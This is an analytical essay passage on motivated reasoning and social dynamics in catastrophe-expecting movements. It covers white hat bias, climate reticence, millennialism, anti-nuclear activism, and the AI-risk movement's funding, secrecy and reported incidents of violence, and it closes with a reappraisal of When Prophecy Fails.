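Researchers can look for the same tendency in what scientists publish. In 2010 the obesity researchers Cope and Allison coined the term "white hat bias", after the hats worn by heroes in old Westerns, for the distortion of research to serve ends that people consider righteous. They checked how other papers had described two well-known studies of sugary drinks and body weight, published by James and colleagues in 2004 and Ebbeling and colleagues in 2006. Each study had both statistically significant and nonsignificant results, so a later writer could choose which to mention. The economist Jayson Lusk quotes Cope and Allison's counts in *Do Scientists Mislead?*

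| How later papers described the study | James and colleagues | Ebbeling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated the evidence that cutting sugary drinks reduces obesity | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Described the findings accurately and in full | 12.7% | 33% |
| Understated the evidence | 3.5% | 0% |

Careless reading alone should produce errors in both directions. Here overstatement of the older study was about 24 times as common as understatement. That is strong evidence of a slant, but weaker evidence that righteousness caused it, since scientists in every field prefer to cite positive results and would probably do so for a study of shoe sizes. (The percentages may not cover every paper. Cope and Allison reviewed 165 that cited the older study, but the four that understated it can make up 3.5% only of about 114.)

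FoodNavigator-USA's *Study claims obesity research is distorted* (2009) reported that Cope and Allison had both received money from food and drink companies, among many other sources, and that Cope had just accepted a job with a soy ingredients company. Allison said that his industry contacts had not prompted the research. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for researchers who review evidence on commercial products, considers the worry about white hat bias greatly overstated. It cites a 2018 review in which the odds of reporting little or no harm from sugary drinks were 57 times as high for industry-related studies as for independent ones. At that ratio, if 10% of the independent studies had reported little or no harm, about 86% of the industry-related studies would have.

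The conclusion that many papers overstated has since gained support. *Beverages*, a review prepared for Nordic dietary guidelines, describes six randomised trials that compared sugary drinks with sugar-free ones. Body weight was higher with the sugary drinks in all six trials, and the difference was statistically significant in two. But the papers that Cope and Allison criticised still misreported the evidence available at the time. A campaigner can likewise exaggerate the evidence for a danger that turns out to be real.

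A good cause can also make people too hopeful. Catalog of Bias' *White hat bias* reports an analysis of 437 articles that cited a trial of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Of these, 55.8% mentioned only benefits and 6.4% only harms. Some writers may have wanted only the trial's main result, but urgency also favoured good news, because in a pandemic it was humane to hope for a treatment that worked.

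### Being effective and being honest

In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the difficulty advocates face. Critics have quoted him ever since as proof that scientists exaggerate on purpose, usually choosing the part where he said that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios", make dramatic statements and say little about their doubts.

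That sentence came in the middle of a longer statement. Schneider first said that the scientific method binds scientists to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat. But scientists are also human beings, he said, who would like to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. To do that they need public support, which requires a lot of media coverage, so they have to offer scary scenarios. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve. He said each scientist has to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

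In 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote in the American Physical Society's newsletter that Schneider had advised scientists to consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had never said it, and Simon told the editor so after the issue had gone to press. Schneider replied that even the version Simon then called correct was misleading, because it left out the ending and the words "double ethical bind". He said he had been complaining about interviews too short to cover both the dangers and the caveats. Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world* adds his claim that he had meant his original remarks as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media.

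In the full passage, Schneider does not recommend lying, but he does describe leaving out doubts as something the media force on scientists. He hopes scientists can be both effective and honest, but does not explain there how to manage it. Elsewhere he offered two remedies. Scientists could choose metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and they could publish articles and books in increasing detail so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. The first is better, because most people who see a frightening ten-second clip will never read the articles or books.

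His critics accused him of misleading people about the climate by leaving things out, and they did the same with his words. Apart from the invented sentence, everything they quoted was something he had said, but what they omitted made the quotation misleading.

### The case that scientists say too little

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that old climate forecasts mostly look too mild. If advocacy had inflated scientists' warnings, those forecasts should look too alarming by now. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost might release. The first IPCC report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, but Brysse and colleagues found more underestimates than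 overestimates in the later reports, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama".

They blamed the professional norms of science. Scientists value restraint, dispassion and scepticism, and they expect anyone who challenges accepted knowledge to carry the burden of proof. Standard statistical tests have a similar slant, with stricter limits on the risk of reporting an effect that isn't there than on the risk of missing one that is. Dramatic results also stir emotion, which scientists distrust in themselves and each other. So an alarming finding needs more evidence than a reassuring one, and a scientist who wants to keep colleagues' respect will tend to favour the milder figure.

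Public criticism has the same effect. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and a *Washington Times* editorial accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that for many climate scenarios scientists' best guesses had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's reports, which would mean the reports understated what their own authors believed.

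Brysse and colleagues did not think fear of critics fully explained the pattern. They pointed out that geologists had resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. No industry was pressuring the geologists in that dispute, and some of them seem to have disliked the idea partly because it was so dramatic.

Their most detailed case is the IPCC's 2007 report, which projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The report left out any rapid acceleration in the flow of polar ice into the sea, because the models of it were unreliable. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of as much as two metres. The climate modeller James Hansen had complained of such caution in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*. He also quoted Richard Alley, an IPCC lead author, who defended it by saying that "we don't know enough to give an answer". Alley's position was honest,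 but a reader who saw only the range could easily have taken 0.59 metres for the worst case.

Later evidence supports a narrower version of the argument. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (2018) found that the IPCC's upper projections were generally lower than those of individual studies. This might reflect the caution of a body that works by consensus, or only a difference in what "upper" means. Two groups with identical beliefs will publish different upper projections if one reports the level it thinks the sea has a 17% chance of exceeding and the other reports the level with a 5% chance. The comparison is also only between projections, and the actual rise in sea level may match neither.

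The IPCC's projections have done better in comparisons with measured sea level. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that in 1996 the IPCC's most likely projection was a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and that the sea rose about 9 cm. The same projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 cm. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections agreed with satellite measurements over 96% of the ocean's area. The projections that disagreed were too high in some places and too low in others, and they tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water.

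Scientists therefore seem to have been too cautious about the ice sheets, the least understood and most dramatic part of the problem, without being far wrong about the total so far. That is still a serious failing for someone worried about extinction, since a catastrophe would come from the part scientists understand least. But the finding concerns a large international body that has to reach consensus. Researchers who leave to found a campaign escape most of the pressure to sound moderate and may face pressure to sound alarmed.

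### Three ways to overstate a danger

Suppose five equally good models estimate the chance of some disaster. One gives 20% and the other four give 1% each, for an average of about 5%. A campaigner goes on television and leaves viewers thinking the chance is 20%.

He may believe the figure, perhaps because he has spent months defending the alarming model against its critics and has come to trust it more than the evidence justifies. He would then give his wife the same figure and bet his own money on it. This is sincere inflation, and the debating experiments suggest how it can happen to an honest person.

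He may instead believe the chance is 5% but say 20% because the lower figure wouldn't get him on television. That is deliberate exaggeration, and a lower figure in his emails or in a conversation with a colleague would be evidence of it.

Or he may say, truthfully, that "a respected model puts the chance at one in five" and not mention the other four models. He has not lied, and he may not have fooled himself either. A fact-checker could approve every sentence, and only a viewer who already knew about the other models would notice the omission. This is the selective emphasis Schneider described, and anyone with ten seconds to speak has to do some of it.

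Critics of a movement often treat all three as dishonesty, although only deliberate exaggeration requires saying something the speaker doesn't believe. Someone playing down a danger could do the same three things with the four reassuring models. Counts of published errors don't distinguish the three, because they don't show what any author privately believed. Cope and Allison, for example, found some papers that were plainly false and others that were only lopsided.

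Arguing selectively can also change what the campaigner believes. A campaigner who mentions only the alarming model, because time is short, will spend his days collecting arguments for it and answering objections to it. The debaters' beliefs shifted after they did this for just 15 minutes, for a side they had not chosen.

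## How do movements that expect catastrophe think and organise?

People who campaign to prevent a global catastrophe usually work in groups. The group gives them reasons to act, friends and sometimes a salary, and they could lose all of these by changing their minds. Scholars have studied such groups for decades. Most of the groups they studied expected a religious or nuclear catastrophe, but the concepts from this research also help to describe people who expect one from AI.

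### Disasters that people can still prevent

Many believers who expect the end of the world think nobody can stop it. Dispensationalists, evangelical Christians who read the Bible as a fixed timetable for the last days, hold that God has already settled the outcome, and some consider it heresy to promote peace in the Middle East. Wojcik (2011) contrasts this fatalism with avertive apocalypticism, the belief that catastrophe is near but people can prevent it if they act in time.

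One of his examples is Veronica Lueken, a New York woman who reported messages from the Virgin Mary for more than 20 years. The messages warned that a comet, a third world war and other disasters would soon kill three-quarters of humanity unless people prayed, did penance and returned to traditional Catholicism. Wojcik also finds avertive beliefs in secular works such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), which described how nuclear war could end civilisation and argued for disarmament. Lueken and Schell both made their warnings conditional, which gives believers an explanation if the disaster never comes.

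Lueken's followers had to take her word for what would satisfy God, whereas anyone could examine Schell's claim that disarmament would prevent a nuclear war. Members of a secular movement start to resemble Lueken's followers if they accept a remedy because a respected person recommends it and can't say why it would work.

Most people who campaign about AI hold an avertive belief, meaning that they think catastrophe can still be prevented. Like the farmer in Harris's orchard studies, who could still save his daughter, they have a reason to give a high estimate of the danger. But every useful warning makes the same assumption, including a lifeguard's shout about a dangerous current, which assumes that the swimmers can still turn back.

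### Four attitudes to the end of the world

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes looked for older patterns in modern hopes and fears about technology. He starts from millennialism, the expectation that this world will be destroyed and a perfect one will replace it. Christian versions differ over how much people can do to bring that world about. Premillennialists expect terrible suffering before Christ returns, and think believers can do little in the meantime except save souls. Amillennialists believe that the promised age has already begun, for example in the Church. Postmillennialists think that people have to build the perfect society themselves.

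Hughes finds all three in Marxism. Some Marxists expected capitalism to destroy itself whatever anyone did, some admirers of Stalin thought paradise already existed in the Soviet Union, and Leninists thought a revolutionary party had to bring it about. He then describes four tendencies that can distort judgment about the future, and gives a case where each was or would be reasonable.

| Tendency | The bias | When the attitude makes sense |
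|---|---|---|
| Utopian | Too much optimism about where history is heading | The end of the Cold War, 1989–91 |
| Apocalyptic | Too much pessimism | The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| Fatalist | Assuming that nothing people do can change the outcome | A burst of gamma rays from colliding stars |
| Messianic | Assuming that one person, group or project has a unique part to play | The careers of Gandhi, Einstein and Hitler |

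Each attitude is sometimes correct, so a speaker who has one is not necessarily wrong. Hughes suggests that people apply the list to themselves, by asking what evidence they may have ignored because it would spoil their mood. He is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, so he was examining his own side as well as its opponents.

His best illustration is Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, two technologists who expected much the same inventions on much the same schedule. Kurzweil thought these inventions would let people merge with intelligent machines and escape death, while Joy thought they might wipe humanity out, and in 2000 he called on the world to give up research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. Deciding which outcome was more likely required evidence beyond their shared forecast, and without it, temperament could easily determine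 what each man expected.

Hughes adds that all four tendencies lead people to neglect ordinary politics. Fatalists see no point in it, and people who believe their own project will save the world want approval for the project more than support for a law. He also thinks apocalyptic worry can do good by forcing slow institutions to act, and partly credits it with getting the world's computers repaired before 2000.

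### Reasons to act, and how they conflict

The sociologist Robert Benford studied the US nuclear disarmament movement during the 1980s by taking part in its activities openly as a researcher, interviewing activists and analysing their documents. *Dramaturgy and Social Movements* (Benford and Hunt, 1992) describes these methods. In *"You Could Be the Hundredth Monkey"* (1993), Benford identified four "vocabularies of motive", the kinds of reasons that activists gave to each other, to recruits and to puzzled relatives.

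Activists talked about severity (how terrible a nuclear war would be), urgency (why people had to act now), efficacy (why their actions could make a difference) and propriety (why taking part was a duty). By "urgency" Benford meant only the shortage of time. His title refers to a legend popular in the movement, in which a new habit spread to every monkey in the region once a hundredth monkey had learned it. The legend is false, but it gave each recruit a reason to think that one more person might be enough.

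*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) summarises research finding that activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. This is understandable, because collecting signatures outside a supermarket looks feeble if a war could start on any day and destroy civilisation within hours. *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986) criticised the movement's public campaigns on similar grounds, saying their frightening tactics had numbed many people.

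The activists made up for the loss by talking more about duty. This kept them going, but it also gave them less reason to respond to evidence. People who campaign because it is right, rather than because it will probably work, don't have to reconsider however often they fail. They also have less need to ask whether the remedy works or how likely the disaster is.

Benford's qualitative fieldwork closely describes how activists managed their own despair, but he did not measure how many felt it or how strongly. Benford and Snow said that researchers still needed to find out when movements adopt each kind of reason and how much difference it makes.

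In 1985 about 175 people gathered at a peace camp near Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles US nuclear weapons. Two survivors of the atomic bombings described their experiences. Then an American airman tried to speak. He had flown over Hiroshima soon after the attack to film the damage, and he broke down and embraced the survivors. Nearly everyone wept. The host called it "an extraordinary reconciliation" and told the crowd to take its spirit home and put it to work, and people stood and applauded. Benford and Hunt thought the scene made the audience feel both a duty to act and that they could succeed, since even a man who had served on that mission could change sides. The organisers had carefully planned the emotional effect, but the bombing and the airman's grief were real.

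Movements also need events like this to survive. Benford and Hunt describe a peace group known for street theatre and for demonstrators who played dead. When it turned to reorganising itself in 1983, most of its supporters found the meetings boring and drifted away. Without the excitement, the group disbanded six months later, although the danger of nuclear war remained. Leaders who have seen this happen have a reason to keep members feeling that the crisis is at its height, regardless of the evidence that year.

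People worried about AI have faced the same loss of hope. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He put humanity's chance of survival close to zero and suggested that people work to increase their "dignity", which he measured by how much they improved those odds. Benford's activists had made a similar move from hope to duty, but Yudkowsky still judged actions by their effect on the odds.

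*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), an essay by a software engineer critical of the movement, describes a winter ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025. Nearly 500 people sang and listened to readings while the chandeliers went dark one by one. Raymond Arnold, who founded the ceremony, told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Afterwards people could sit together around a fire. A contributor to a PBS roundtable on apocalyptic belief argued that such communities offer an intimacy and purpose that ordinary life seldom matches. If so, someone who comes to doubt the danger risks losing that intimacy and purpose too.

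### Resembling a religion

Writing about AI often compares it with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular books by roboticists and futurists follow the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In his account, these writers feel trapped in a flawed world and a failing body, and expect a transformed world in which people have perfect bodies or none. He thought the story also helped them win prestige and research money. For *"Blessed by the Algorithm"* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler collected tweets in which people credited their luck online to an algorithm's blessing. She took the tweets as a sign that people think about AI in religious terms even in a supposedly secular setting.

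Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, apply the comparison to today's public figures. They read posts, books, interviews and news reports the way scholars read scripture, and conclude that "AI prophets" gain authority by repeating a biblical pattern in which doom comes with an offer of salvation. They count optimists among these prophets, citing a 2017 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that people have a duty to restore optimism about the future and that technology is the only way he knows to do it.

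This is an interpretation of selected texts, with no count of how often the pattern appears and no comparison group. None of the people studied claimed a connection with biblical prophecy. Lagerkvist and colleagues say speakers may follow the pattern without knowing it, so a denial could not count against the theory. The pattern is also so broad that good medical advice can fit it. A doctor who tells a heavy smoker that he is in trouble, that he will die early if he goes on, and that he can have a new life if he stops has given a warning, a prophecy of doom and a promise of salvation.

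So a claim is not false just because it resembles a religious belief. Hughes made this point himself when he distinguished the fear of nuclear war, which could really happen, from the fear of a supernatural event in a prophecy. In *The Apocalypse from Below*, Davidson (2024) goes further and defends the use of apocalyptic language by political movements, including climate activists. Expecting the world to end soon also does not mean that someone belongs to a movement. Petrova (2026) reported in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that many Americans expect it.

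The comparison is a reason to check the evidence for an existential risk, though it can't show whether that evidence is sound. Bostrom worried that people overrate disasters that make good stories, and the end of the world followed by paradise is a very old story. An argument that fits this story may therefore convince people more easily than its evidence justifies.

### Who joins, who pays and who objects

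Today's AI-risk movement grew largely out of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It now includes research institutes, grantmakers, protest groups and employees of AI companies. Some of the most useful criticism of the AI-risk movement has come from people in or close to it.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that he thought the risk was real and important but distrusted people who considered catastrophe almost certain. One reason he gave was a selection effect on both people and arguments, since those who find the case for danger convincing are the ones who stay to develop it.

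Suppose 200 students at a summer school hear the case that AI is dangerous. Twenty are convinced, and each writes two papers or essays a year about it for the next five years. The other 180 go back to their own subjects and write five replies between them. A newcomer will then find 200 pieces that take the danger seriously and five that don't, although nine out of ten students were unpersuaded.

Sempere described what he had seen and did not count the missing arguments. He also admitted that he was reacting to views he had met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. The same objection could be made to experts in any field, since most people who study volcanoes found them interesting to begin with, and we still believe them. Volcanologists, though, regularly learn from eruptions where they were wrong, and nobody could learn that from human extinction. The movement has also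 gained people who did not come through its summer schools. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent modern AI, spent decades in the field before he left Google in 2023 to warn about it. Converts like him weaken the objection, though the famous ones are themselves a selection from all the researchers who considered the question.

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, was for years the largest funder of work on AI risk. Its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation publishes its grants, so anyone can check how much of the field has depended on it. The records don't show whether the money changed anyone's beliefs, because a foundation that thinks AI is dangerous will look for researchers who already agree and who would hold the same views if somebody else paid them.

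Grba (2025) is harsher in *Insidious Imaginaries*. He notes that existential risk studies attracted technology money as the field became prominent, and complains that its scholars prefer to think about AI when other dangers have far more data behind them. His article is a critic's overview and has no new data on what donors influenced. Effective altruists answer the complaint about priorities by saying that they look for problems other people neglect. By that standard, the next million dollars may be poorly spent on a danger that already has plenty of data and thousands of researchers. This reasoning explains why they study AI more than climate change, but it does not support any particular estimate of the risk.

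Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, criticised the field's foundations in *Democratising Risk*, first published in 2021. They argued that the field's most influential approach mixed the study of extinction with a vision of a high-tech future that most people don't share. They wanted scholars to state their moral and factual assumptions, learn from other fields that assess risk, involve a wider range of people and make their judgments more democratic.

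Peace activists in Austin, Texas, held a free barbecue in a poor neighbourhood to recruit members of minority groups to the disarmament movement. One Black man told an activist that a nuclear war would be about the best thing that could happen, because "we'd finally be on an equal footing with white folks". The activists had assumed that everyone would rank the dangers as they did, and Benford and Hunt used the man's remark to show how a movement's message can fail to fit the lives of the people it is trying to recruit.

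The public should have a say in how much risk is acceptable and what would count as a good future, but a vote can't settle how likely a machine is to escape human control. A more varied group of experts might improve that estimate by noticing assumptions that people with similar backgrounds share.

The paper became better known for the dispute over its publication than for its argument. In *Democratising Risk – or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer wrote that the dispute had cost her and Kemp friends, collaborators and mentors, and that some people feared donors would stop funding them or their institutions. Some readers replied that colleagues might have opposed the paper because they thought it was weak. Both could be true, and outsiders have only the testimony of those involved. In 2023, however, one funder, Open Philanthropy, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change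 its mind about AI risk. Such a contest makes it easier to dispute a funder's conclusions, but it may not help people who want to criticise the funder itself.

Members may also defer to one another. If 30 people at a conference put the risk near 20%, and 25 of them took the number from the other five, the apparent consensus rests on five judgments. Deferring is often sensible for a newcomer who can't assess a technical argument, but it makes agreement look stronger than it is. The evidence that this happens in the AI-risk movement is mostly testimony. Duncan describes a scene in which friendships, love affairs and grants overlap, so someone who disputes a senior figure's estimate may be disputing a friend's or an employer's. Ahmed and colleagues, in a more systematic ethnography, also found a close-knit community at some risk of thinking alike. Neither source shows how much deference has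 changed anyone's estimate, or in which direction.

### Living in an emergency

Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that taught reasoning skills to many people in the movement, noticed people putting parts of their lives on hold because of AI. In a 2022 post, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"? And AI risk*, she asked when that made sense.

Salamon's answer depended partly on time. People can get more done this week by skipping sleep, exercise and meals with friends, but they will get less done in later weeks. That makes sense for someone with a deadline on Friday, but not for someone whose emergency will last ten years. Her answer also depended on whether people know what to do. Someone whose house is on fire should get out and call for help, which takes little reflection, but nobody has an equally clear procedure for making superintelligent AI safe. Salamon thought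 people needed spare time and attention to notice what their current plans were missing, and that they lose these first in an emergency.

Her argument rests on experience and common sense, and she presented parts of it as personal opinion. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years could reply that the deadline is now close enough for a sprint. That reply addresses the time available but not the choice of plan. Someone who sincerely believes in the deadline could still spend those two years working very hard on a plan that a month's thought would have ruled out.

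### Building the danger first

Some people have taken the belief that AI might kill everyone as a reason to build it quickly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, the company calls its position a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave the lead to others. The company also argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that researchers may be unable to study the most serious problems without access to the most advanced models.

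Some of its employees are uncomfortable with the bet. Duncan writes that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before he would have received his shares. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed within hours and put the chance at more than one in ten within a decade. Both seem to have believed that AI could be catastrophic, so that belief alone can't settle whether a person should work there.

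In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause on its own if necessary. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Such a broad alliance shows that distrust of the company is widespread, but not whether its bet on building the technology it warns about is a bad one.

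Whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining the race depends on how much it speeds up the race and how much safety its lead adds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company stays out. If it joins and takes the lead, and its better methods remove a quarter of the risk, the chance falls to 15%. But suppose that having another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, so that the risk before those methods take effect rises to 28%. Removing a quarter then leaves 21%, slightly worse than if the company had stayed out. The break-even point is a rise to about 26.7%. People can disagree about the speed-up and the safety gain while agreeing that the danger is enormous.

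The company's staff have strong motives to believe that its lead greatly improves safety, because the belief lets them do exciting, well-paid work and regard it as a duty. In Hughes's terms, the temptation is messianic, since it is pleasant to think that humanity needs one's own team to win. People who refuse to join are similarly tempted to think that their refusal matters, even if a competitor would hire someone else the next day.

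Many scientists joined the project to build the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. Most of his colleagues stayed. They may have had other good reasons, such as ending the war with Japan, but the threat that had led many of them to join was gone. Anyone who joins a race because of a rival could usefully write down beforehand what would make them stop.

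### Keeping secrets

Urgency can also justify hiding information. In 2005 Kurzweil and Joy, who disagreed sharply about the future, both condemned scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They feared that terrorists would use it as a recipe, and called for international agreements to limit such publications. Hughes notes that about a year later a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against the strain. The case shows that secrecy can delay defences as well as weapons, though it does not prove that publishing was safe, because an attack could still come decades later.

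AI researchers have faced the same choice. In 2018 Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to publish them. It worried that its discoveries might help other people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. The reason was coherent, but the policy prevented outsiders from judging most of the institute's new work. An organisation that asks the public to accept an alarming forecast while withholding some of the research behind its thinking is asking for trust. Sceptics cannot tell whether it withheld a result because the result was dangerous or because it was disappointing. Companies that build AI have a similar excuse for secrecy, which also protects their profits.

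### Threats and violence

If a handful of people were about to kill everyone on Earth, stopping them by force might seem right. Hughes warned in 2008 that violence becomes more likely when people who expect an apocalypse give particular scientists or companies a special role in it. He cited the Unabomber, who attacked people he blamed for technological society, and he recommended regulating whole industries rather than campaigning against individuals.

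Critics often cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, which said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international ban, as they enforce other agreements, and he has opposed violence by individuals. A reader might still go from accepting force by states to accepting violence by individuals, particularly if they have concluded that governments will do nothing.

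The known incidents involved individuals or very small groups. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay in their offices after a reported threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to its money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted on its public chat server but had no role in the organisation.

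Duncan also mentions a splinter sect from the movement's early circles whose members have been linked to six deaths, including those of a landlord and a US border agent. The killings show that a small group with extreme beliefs can become violent, but they were not attempts to stop anyone from building AI.

Such attacks have little support under the decision rule, even for someone who believes the risk is very high. Many companies in several countries are building advanced AI, so injuring one executive would remove almost none of the danger and could easily increase it by discrediting the people who want to regulate the industry. The harm also includes the lives of the victims. Someone who considers only the size of the possible loss, rather than what an attack would achieve, can miss these points.

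Any campaign would suffer by seeming to approve of violence, so condemning it is weak evidence of what a group believes. Stop AI's decision to report one of its own members to the police is better evidence. But groups can expel only people who have joined. Abrams argued that less apocalyptic rhetoric would help to prevent violence, though some campaigners sincerely think everyone may soon die. They can say so and add that violence would not help, but they can't control who hears only the warning.

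## What happens when the predicted disaster does not come?

Movements that expect a catastrophe sometimes name dates, and so far the world has not ended on any of them. The popular belief that members then become more convinced and start recruiting rests largely on one small group near Chicago in 1954, and much of the familiar story about that group is wrong. People apply this belief to religious sects and also to anyone who keeps warning of a danger after a forecast has failed.

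### The flood of 21 December 1954

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a suburban housewife who believed that beings from space wrote messages through her hand. According to one message, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. The most important followers were Lillian Laughead and her husband Charles, a doctor who lost his job at a university health centre for promoting Martin's teachings. The psychologists read about the prediction in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, posing as believers.

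In their account, the group had made little effort to recruit and turned most reporters away. On the night of the 20th, members waited at Martin's house with a password ready and all the metal removed from their clothes, but no saucer came. Early the next morning, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members then contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the saucers were only late.

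The psychologists had expected something like this. They argued that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, find it very hard to accept that the belief was false, and that each new convert makes it seem true after all. Festinger called the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs "cognitive dissonance". A year later he published a general theory of it, which became one of the best known in psychology.

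### Festinger's own notes

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the 1950s. He found that the group had been recruiting since the spring. In May 1954 Charles Laughead published a message, supposedly from space, that urged believers to gather people and tell them about the saucers. In August he sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none of them printed it, but one magazine ran it in September and a sequel in October. Martin also talked to local schoolchildren about her beliefs, and parents complained.

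The authors interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man came to the house to sell cemetery plots, and Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prediction to him. On 18 December, after the saucers had missed a first appointment, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. In the book, the salesman's visit belongs to the period of little recruiting, while the sergeant's illustrates the group's new zeal. (Some of Kelly's own evidence has a similar weakness. He quotes notes from 18 and 19 December about eager recruiting, which Festinger could have put down to that first disappointment. The articles from the spring and summer are harder to explain away.)

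The researchers also helped to produce what they reported. Martin treated Riecken, whom she called Brother Henry, as a spiritual authority, and he played along. When the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed members to admit that they had not come, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his own faith and asked for help. Laughead described everything he had sacrificed and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

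The speech and the message are the most vivid evidence that belief survived the failed prediction, but both followed a researcher's prompting. Another observer claimed to have dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took the dream as independent confirmation. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* estimates that the researchers and their hired observers made up a third of the membership.

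The group then fell apart. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on to teach new followers under another name, and none of the 24 volumes of teachings they compiled defends the prophecy or mentions the cancelled flood. The Laugheads never formally recanted and kept believing in messages from space, but Kelly found no sign that they tried to spread the flood prophecy.

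Kelly concludes that the three researchers knew their central claims were false. His documents show that they knew about the earlier recruiting and left out most of their own influence. The book also describes a faithful member who kept a sealed box of prophecies and would not open it. Riecken had actually given the box to one of the paid observers, and it is hard to see how that could be an honest mistake. But Riecken seems to have taken Laughead's speech as real support for the theory. The researchers searched their material for support for the conclusion they wanted, which is the biased search Kunda described. They may have talked themselves into the main thesis even while they were deceiving readers about the details.

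### What became of other groups

Scholars who looked for the same pattern elsewhere mostly did not find it. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i splinter group, neither of which recruited intensively after a failed prediction, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose recruiting suffered.

For decades, however, specialists accepted the milder claim that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, already criticized Festinger's study, but argued that a prediction is only one part of a group's life, alongside its other beliefs, rituals and friendships. When the predicted event does not happen, members decide that it happened invisibly. His main example is the Universal Link, a network of spiritualists who expected a revelation involving nuclear energy by Christmas 1967. Nobody saw anything, but within a year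 members were saying that a great outpouring of cosmic energy had taken place on a level that most people could not perceive. The followers of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, had done the same in 1814. She announced at 64 that she would give birth to a holy child. When she died without giving birth, a disciple explained that the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven.

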